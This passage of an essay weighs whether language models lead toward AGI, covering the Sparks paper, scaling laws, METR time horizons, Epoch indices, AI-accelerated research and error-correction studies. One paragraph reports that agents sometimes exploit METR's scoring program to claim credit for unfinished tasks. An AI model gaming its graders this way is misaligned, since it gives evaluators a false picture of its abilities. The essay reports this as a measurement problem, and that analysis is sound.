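Each program that Dreyfus discussed did one kind of job, and its programmers supplied most of the method. Arthur Samuel's program could only play draughts, and Herbert Gelernter's could only prove theorems in geometry. STUDENT, which solved algebra problems stated in words, seemed to understand English but could fail when a sentence departed from the expected pattern. It treated "the number of times I went to the movies" as a multiplication, because it interpreted "times" as an operator wherever the word appeared. Success with one program therefore gave little reason to expect success with the next, which somebody would have to write largely from scratch.

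Language models acquire their abilities differently. Developers apply one training method to a huge collection of text, and the resulting model can translate, write programs, explain a contract and solve algebra problems, though nobody wrote a separate routine for each task. Some of these abilities surprised the developers. When a single method keeps producing abilities that nobody planned, it is reasonable to expect it to produce more. This is the best reply to the third premise, and it gives believers in the same method some evidence, though well short of proof.

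The failures of the 1960s are also weaker evidence against language models than they first appear. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe two early schools of AI. One used logic to manipulate symbols and took problem solving as its model of intelligence. The other simulated the interactions of neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Language models descend from the second school, while Hubert's 1965 paper mostly attacked the first. He recommended research into machines that process information more globally and are less bound by rules, which loosely describes a neural network.

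But the reply has a weakness. If a model's breadth merely reflects the range of its training text, progress could stop at whatever people rarely write down, such as how someone gradually gets good at a new job.

Results so far are mixed. On the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4 at reasoning on unfamiliar problems but no higher at storing long-term memories. A sceptic in 2023 could have called either weakness a limit that language models would not get past, and would have been wrong about reasoning.

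Expert opinion at the time does not reliably distinguish a precursor from a dead end. Researchers dismissed perceptrons, simple neural networks whose approach was later vindicated, and companies praised expert systems that they later abandoned.

### The "Sparks" paper

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, was the first prominent statement that a language model was an early stage of AGI. They had access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it, and concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The Decoder reports that they called GPT-4 only the first step on the road to increasingly general systems, almost exactly the wording Bar-Hillel had warned about.

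GPT-4 might have seen the answers to standard benchmarks during training, so the Microsoft researchers mostly invented their own tasks. They asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, although the version they tested worked only with text. They repeated the request over about a month as OpenAI refined the model, and the drawings got better. When they deleted the horn from the code, GPT-4 put it back in the right place. It also wrote a proof in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, answered programming interview questions and worked out what characters in a story believed.

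"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also reported failures. When GPT-4 had to answer sums like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 immediately, it got only 58 per cent right, even with single-digit numbers. When the researchers asked it to write out the intermediate steps, it got every sum right with numbers up to 40. They thought it struggled because a model that produces one word after another can't plan ahead or go back and revise. They also said it lacked long-term memory and continual learning, among other things. Although their paper made the early-stage claim famous, they suggested that AGI might need a new paradigm that went beyond next-word prediction.

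*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* describes its approach as subjective and informal, and says it may not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation. Ece Kamar, a co-author, said GPT-4's behaviours "are not always consistent", as quoted in WinBuzzer's *Microsoft's Researchers Find Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). This inconsistency matters because the paper is built around examples, and readers can't tell how many attempts failed for each one that worked.

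Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University suggested, according to WinBuzzer, that the paper was a public relations pitch disguised as research. The suspicion was understandable because Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, although a financial interest doesn't make the results false. A more serious problem was that outsiders couldn't repeat the tests. OnMSFT's *Microsoft says new AI exhibits signs of human-like reasoning abilities* reports that, according to Microsoft, the public version of GPT-4 was less capable than the one its researchers had used. If the public version drew a bad unicorn, the cause could be a flaw in the paper or the difference between the two versions.

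"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" seems to have overstated GPT-4's abilities, judging by later tests. It described the model's performance on new and difficult tasks as strikingly close to human level, but GPT-4's total score on the ten-ability test was low. Researchers have since adopted stricter methods, such as fixed scoring and private tasks.

The paper was more accurate about what GPT-4 lacked. Developers have since dealt with much of the planning problem by training models to write out their working. This extended the existing method, as its supporters would have hoped, although the training used reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which goes beyond next-word prediction. Long-term memory did not improve in the same way. The paper's claim that GPT-4 was an early stage of AGI has therefore held up better than a sceptic in 2023 might have expected, but only an AGI descended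 from GPT-4 would fully confirm it, and none exists yet.

### How strong the case is in each sense

These verdicts assume that somebody eventually builds AGI.

| How language models would contribute | Strength of the case in late 2026 | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Same method made larger | Uncertain. Extending the method has removed some serious obstacles, but GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories. | Larger models stop gaining on the abilities they lack, or a different method reaches AGI first. |
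| Component | Fairly strong. A builder can reuse a model's broad knowledge and add other parts, such as a memory. | An AGI works without a pretrained language model, or uses one only to talk to people. |
| Tool | Strong if AGI arrives within about twenty years, and weaker if it comes much later from unrelated research. | Careful comparisons find that models save researchers little time, or the decisive work turns out to owe them almost nothing. |
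| Source of money, chips and people | Strong, but not enough to make the precursor claim true. | The money runs out and the staff leave long before AGI, or AGI needs different hardware and skills. |

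## Measuring how fast capabilities grow, and what the trend does not show

How likely it is that scaling up current methods will lead to AGI depends partly on how quickly those methods are improving, and at what. Researchers measure this improvement using prediction error, the length of the tasks a model can finish, and combined benchmark scores. Nearly all the results show fast progress, but they mostly cover tasks that a computer can grade. Small differences between the fitted trends also lead to very different predictions.

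### Prediction error and scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and its computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

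L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, or average prediction error per token, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict exactly how a sentence will continue. The middle term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the last is the extra error from limited data.

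For a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes roughly a hundred times as much computing power. The loss then falls to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. Because the loss is −ln *p*, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent.

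An improvement of two percentage points from a hundredfold increase can matter more than it seems, because the loss is an average over every token. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy or unimportant, while a few determine whether a proof or a program works. Small gains can also compound. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a twenty-step job without a mistake about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will do so about 82 per cent of the time. So a smooth fall in loss can accompany a sudden jump in what a model can do, or no visible change, and we can't predict which from the formula.

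The formula also covers only pretraining, while much of the recent progress has come from post-training. Prediction error is still useful for tracking the pretrained models. *AI #197*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its pretrained models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so in the example above it would fall from about 6.9 to 6.1, as if the model were choosing among about six equally likely tokens instead of seven.

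### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures capabilities by the length of task that a model can complete, which is easier to picture. It explains the method on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve of success against task length. The curve has this form:

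P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and k controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80 per cent. If h is 8 hours and k is 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is about 48 minutes. A model can therefore have a long 50 per cent horizon and still be unreliable on tasks that would take a person an hour or two.

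The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A 50 per cent success rate is also an average across tasks with very different results. METR found that, of the tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

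### From four minutes to a working week

The 50 per cent horizon has risen very quickly since GPT-4.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
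| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About one working week |

Astra's result comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. METR presented the new evaluations in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The working-week figure reached the public through press accounts such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026), but METR has not published a horizon for it.

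Estimates of the doubling time depend on which models and tasks the researcher includes. METR's earlier estimate was seven months, which is roughly a threefold increase each year. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in the year that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The November figure shows little sign of a slowdown so far.

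These differences look small but grow quickly when someone extends the trend. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, two years later it would be 40 × 2^(24 ÷ d) hours, where d is the doubling time in months.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 times | About 430 hours, or 11 working weeks |
| 4 months | 64 times | About 2,600 hours, or 15 working months |
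| 3.6 months | 102 times | About 4,100 hours, or two working years |
| 89 days | 295 times | About 11,800 hours, or six working years |

The fastest of these trends gives a horizon 27 times as long as the slowest. An AI that can complete half of the 11-week projects it is given would be a very useful contractor. One that can do the same with six-year projects might do most of what a research team does. Both predictions assume that the trend continues, but a good fit to past data does not guarantee that it will.

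### How far to trust the chart

Long tasks are scarce because timing people on them is expensive. The original calculation relied mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. The November update includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times are estimates, so Astra's working-week figure is partly a guess about how long people would take.

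The results also depend on the tasks and the statistical methods. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and over an hour longer on the revised set. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from following random variation too closely. The correction lowered recent horizons, such as the 14 and a half hours published for Claude Opus 4.6, by up to a fifth.

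Cheating is also a problem, because an agent can sometimes exploit the scoring program and get credit for a task it hasn't done. METR searches for such runs and has several people review them, but it still has to decide how to count them. Its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol included three different horizons, depending on how it counted the cheating runs, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

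The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon, for example, leaves the doubling time unchanged. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, and that could also change the doubling time.

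A more basic difficulty is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch may partly explain a burst of rapid growth on the chart, but it can't explain the latest models' gains, because those models passed it long ago.

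Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that nobody has a scale for AI ability on which each unit means the same improvement. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a gain of five points on a benchmark may be trivial in one part of its range and enormous in another. If Lewis is right, it makes sense to say that METR's horizon doubles every few months, but not that AI's true ability does.

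Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. The human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs don't consist of such tasks. METR also expects time horizons to vary enormously across kinds of work.

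### Two checks from Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses all the scores together to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, like those of an IQ scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5 scored 150. The newest scores in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* are 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra leads in mathematics with 170, but its 164 in software engineering is below Fable's 167.

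A rise in ECI from 150 to 166 between August 2025 and September 2026 is about 15 points a year. The investor and author Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. That would be three doublings a year, or one every four months, close to METR's own estimates. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the rule comes from comparing ECI scores with METR's horizons, and both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

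Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and AI companies have focused on them. Epoch AI saw no similar acceleration on another benchmark, which allowed no outside tools, but it had too little early data to rule one out. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

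FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's collection of mathematics problems, shows how quickly a difficult test can become useless for measuring growth. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier opened in July 2025. Epoch then found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI reports 98 per cent for Astra on this version, and Epoch has declared the tier saturated. The two scores are hard to compare exactly because they come from different versions, but no plausible correction could account for a rise from 5 to 98 per cent. With almost no room above that score, the tier can't measure how much better Astra's successors are.

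### Judgement and useful work

Tests that a computer can mark leave out much of what skilled adults do at work, such as choosing a worthwhile project or recognising a weak argument. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

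There are only a few of these tasks, and METR's staff had to mark the designs by judgement, so the results give only a rough idea of how fast models are improving. But models are improving on them. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Sceptics are right that a gap exists, but this improvement is a reason not to treat it as fixed.

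The widest measured gap comes from work inside the AI companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published how often their agents succeed at tasks that employees give them. Naam calculates from these data an 80 per cent horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates would predict.

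Part of this gap comes from how people define the length of a task. METR's contractors start a task without background knowledge, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect experts and the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks from 33 or 41 times to about three or four, which is still the difference between a day's work and a couple of hours. Employees may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

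Even when AI helps people produce more, the extra output may not be very useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads. This doesn't show that models write bad code, since someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find users. But a large gain on a coding benchmark may lead to a much smaller gain for customers, which affects whether revenue will justify the investment.

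A similar gap appears in AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two case studies can't establish a failure rate, and both models now have successors. But the results fit METR's finding that models can carry out a technical plan more reliably than they can judge whether it is good.

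### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies say their models now do a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern for well-defined tasks of a few days, but people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, and it is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to the public.

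A company can hand many tasks to AI without doing research much faster if the remaining human work takes most of the time. If AI made 26 per cent of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor measure of how fast the models improve.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

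Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. On those figures, Anthropic's scores would have risen only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

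Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, guessing in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Interviewees told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting researchers, and little from AI working alone.

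There are good reasons to doubt the doubling:

- AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability.
- METR notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison.
- Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and catching up is easier than moving the frontier.
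- The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Public models alone don't show a clear doubling either. The leading ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since GPT-5, close to its earlier pace. Thezvi replies that the acceleration appears only when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Including them is reasonable, because a company's best research tools may be months ahead of its products, but outsiders can't check how capable those models are.

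Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR disclosed the removal, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give METR free access to their models, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports criticism that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up research. Some acceleration seems likely. METR's best estimate is a doubling, but nobody outside the two organisations can yet confirm it.

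Even a true doubling would not mean that AI progress had become self-sustaining. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better models. The loop speeds up by itself only if each round of improvement leads to a larger one. For example, the gains shrink if a 10 per cent improvement leads to a further 8 per cent and then 6.4, but grow if it leads to a further 12 per cent.

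Davidson thinks, based on METR's findings, that full automation of AI research will probably come sooner than he had expected, but he raises his estimate of a self-sustaining acceleration only moderately. Researchers still need computing power to test ideas, however many their models propose. Anthropic's apparent doubling counts against the view that this limit already prevents any large speed-up, but the limit could still become severe later. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

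## Checking for abilities that language models may lack

A model can improve quickly at well-specified tasks and still lack an ability that every skilled adult has. Critics of language models most often say that they can't learn from experience after training, need too many examples, make too many mistakes on long tasks, fail outside their training data or don't understand the physical world. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) gives an overlapping list: memory, causality, embodiment (having a body) and symbol grounding (connecting words to the things they stand for).

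Some of these gaps shrink when developers train a better model or improve the software around it. Closing others may require a different way of learning, which would count against the view that today's method will produce AGI.

### Learning from experience after training

Unlike a new employee, a language model doesn't get better at a job by doing it, because its adjustable numbers usually stay fixed once training ends. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, thinks this makes language models a dead end. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they imitate what people say and have no goal in the outside world, so they can't learn from what happens there that they were wrong. He wants systems that learn continually from the consequences of their actions.

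Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a milder version of the complaint to Patel a month later. He said agents can't yet replace an employee, partly because you can't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He expected such problems to take about a decade to solve.

Developers can't just keep training a model while it is in use, because a network stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers, and changing them to learn one thing can destroy another. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums involving the number two. After one round of training on the second set, it could no longer answer the first set properly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces it, but that is a slow and expensive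 way to teach a model what it should have learned during use.

The usual workaround is to have the agent write notes and reread them later. This works well for facts, such as a client's name or the way a company formats its invoices. It is less clear that notes work for skills, since few people could learn to negotiate by rereading their own notes. Agents have still become much more useful. Karpathy reported in January 2026 that agents were writing about 80 per cent of his code, up from about 20 per cent two months earlier.

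Sutton's complaint about goals is only half right for current models. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems gives a model a goal and feedback on whether it succeeded, but this feedback stops when the model is released. A good test would be to give an agent the same job for several months and compare its improvement with a new employee's. High scores on tasks that take a week or less can't show whether an agent would keep improving over that time.

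### Learning from few examples

Well before ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was complaining about how much data neural networks need. His paper *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) discusses training networks with many layers, the technique on which language models are based. In it, he invents the word "schmister" for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Anyone who hears this definition can immediately work out whether they have one. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. In one of his own experiments, seven-month-old babies had learned an abstract, language-like rule in two minutes.

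That criticism was soon outdated. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could read the definition of an invented word and then use the word correctly in a sentence. This is called in-context learning, because the model learns the word from its input without any change to its adjustable numbers.

Google ran a much harder test in 2024 with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. It gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book of about 500 pages, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues later found, in similar experiments, that nearly all the benefit came from the translated examples rather than the grammatical explanations.

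The initial training is still extremely inefficient. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while the DeepMind model with 70 billion adjustable numbers trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair because evolution has already shaped a child's brain, but nobody knows how much of the difference this explains.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, considers this the central problem. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two competitive programming students, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does nearly as well after 100. The models resemble the first student, but most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thought the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and that a system able to learn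 as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

For many uses, how much initial training a model needs doesn't matter, because a model that already knows tax law can advise millions of people. It matters more where examples are scarce, such as in a new branch of science or a company with unusual procedures. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that, after that training, the latest models can learn at least some unfamiliar things efficiently.

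### Reliability over many steps

In a 2023 talk, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it. If each step is correct with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance of getting *n* steps right is *p*^*n*. At 99 per cent per step, the chance of getting 100 steps right is about 37 per cent, and the chance of getting 1,000 right is about 1 in 23,000.

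*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue for optimism. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s* is ln *s* ÷ ln *p*, which rises very steeply as *p* approaches one.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

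Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would make little difference to scores on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. This is one way METR's time horizons could grow exponentially while scores on short tests levelled off.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects itself. To test the first assumption, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. When Qwen3-32B didn't write out any working, it was almost perfect on the first step, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns.

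The researchers then put wrong answers into the record of the conversation. The more errors they added, the worse the models did on the hundredth turn, so one mistake makes the next more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would get about 99.99 per cent of steps right.

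Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also find that the simple formula fits badly. They suggest that tiny inaccuracies build up in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token counts, until the total crosses a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. Their own formula predicts accuracy close to 100 per cent on short tasks and a decline on longer ones. It fitted most of their results, which covered eight kinds of task and about 200,000 prompts, but failed completely in one case. If they are right, a model's accuracy can drop sharply on longer problems even though it processes them in the same way as short ones.

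### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known evidence of such a drop came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
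- In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of counters by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

These puzzles let the researchers increase the difficulty by adding pieces while keeping the rules the same, and a simulator could check every move. They ran each model 25 times at each level and allowed it up to 64,000 tokens. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest puzzles. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt barely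 helped. The Apple researchers suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He attributes the models' failures to the experiment. Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so with enough disks the answer is too long for the model to print. River Crossing with six or more pairs is impossible if the boat holds only three people, yet Apple counted models as failing when they didn't solve these puzzles. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they were nearly always right. He admits that he ran too few trials for strong statistics. The models had also probably seen such programs in training.

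The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but the one about length explains much less. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, but the models failed at around eight, which takes 255 moves and about 2,550 tokens. He replies that the models stopped early to save space, and some outputs did include a note to that effect. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move. The revision also drops the impossible crossings and the largest towers. Most models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

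Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the model still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that can be solved, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. With a boat that size, the same simple routine can be repeated until everyone is across, so having more pairs adds little difficulty. The model had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three.

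Apple had therefore found a real weakness, but mainly in carrying out a method. A model that makes dozens of correct moves before making a mistake has usually worked out what to do. Apple did not let the models write programs, arguing that a student in an integration exam shouldn't use software either. That restriction is reasonable for studying what a network can do unaided, but an employer who wants the puzzle solved would let the model use a computer.

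### How error correction changes the arithmetic

LeCun's calculation multiplies the probabilities of getting each step right because it assumes that one mistake is fatal. If a system checks its work, a later step can repair an earlier one, so the steps are no longer independent and their first-time success rates don't determine the result. Suppose a model gets 99 per cent of steps right and a check finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in a thousand then stays wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

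Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further with Tower of Hanoi. Their system makes a separate request to a model for each move, giving it only the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. It repeats the request until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with this probability:

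*p*^*k* ÷ (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If *p* is 99 per cent and the winning answer needs a lead of three votes, the system chooses the wrong answer about once in a million steps. A tower of 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so the system would finish without a mistake about 34 per cent of the time. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99 per cent. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special reasoning training. Its error rate was closer to one in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough. The system completed all the moves without an error.

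However, voting also assumes independence, meaning that repeated attempts at the same step don't keep making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, show that this assumption fails in Checker Jumping. The models got most moves right almost every time, but on a few hard ones they were wrong more than half the time. If the right answer comes up only 40 per cent of the time, the formula gives it a 23 per cent chance of winning by three votes, so voting lowers accuracy on that step.

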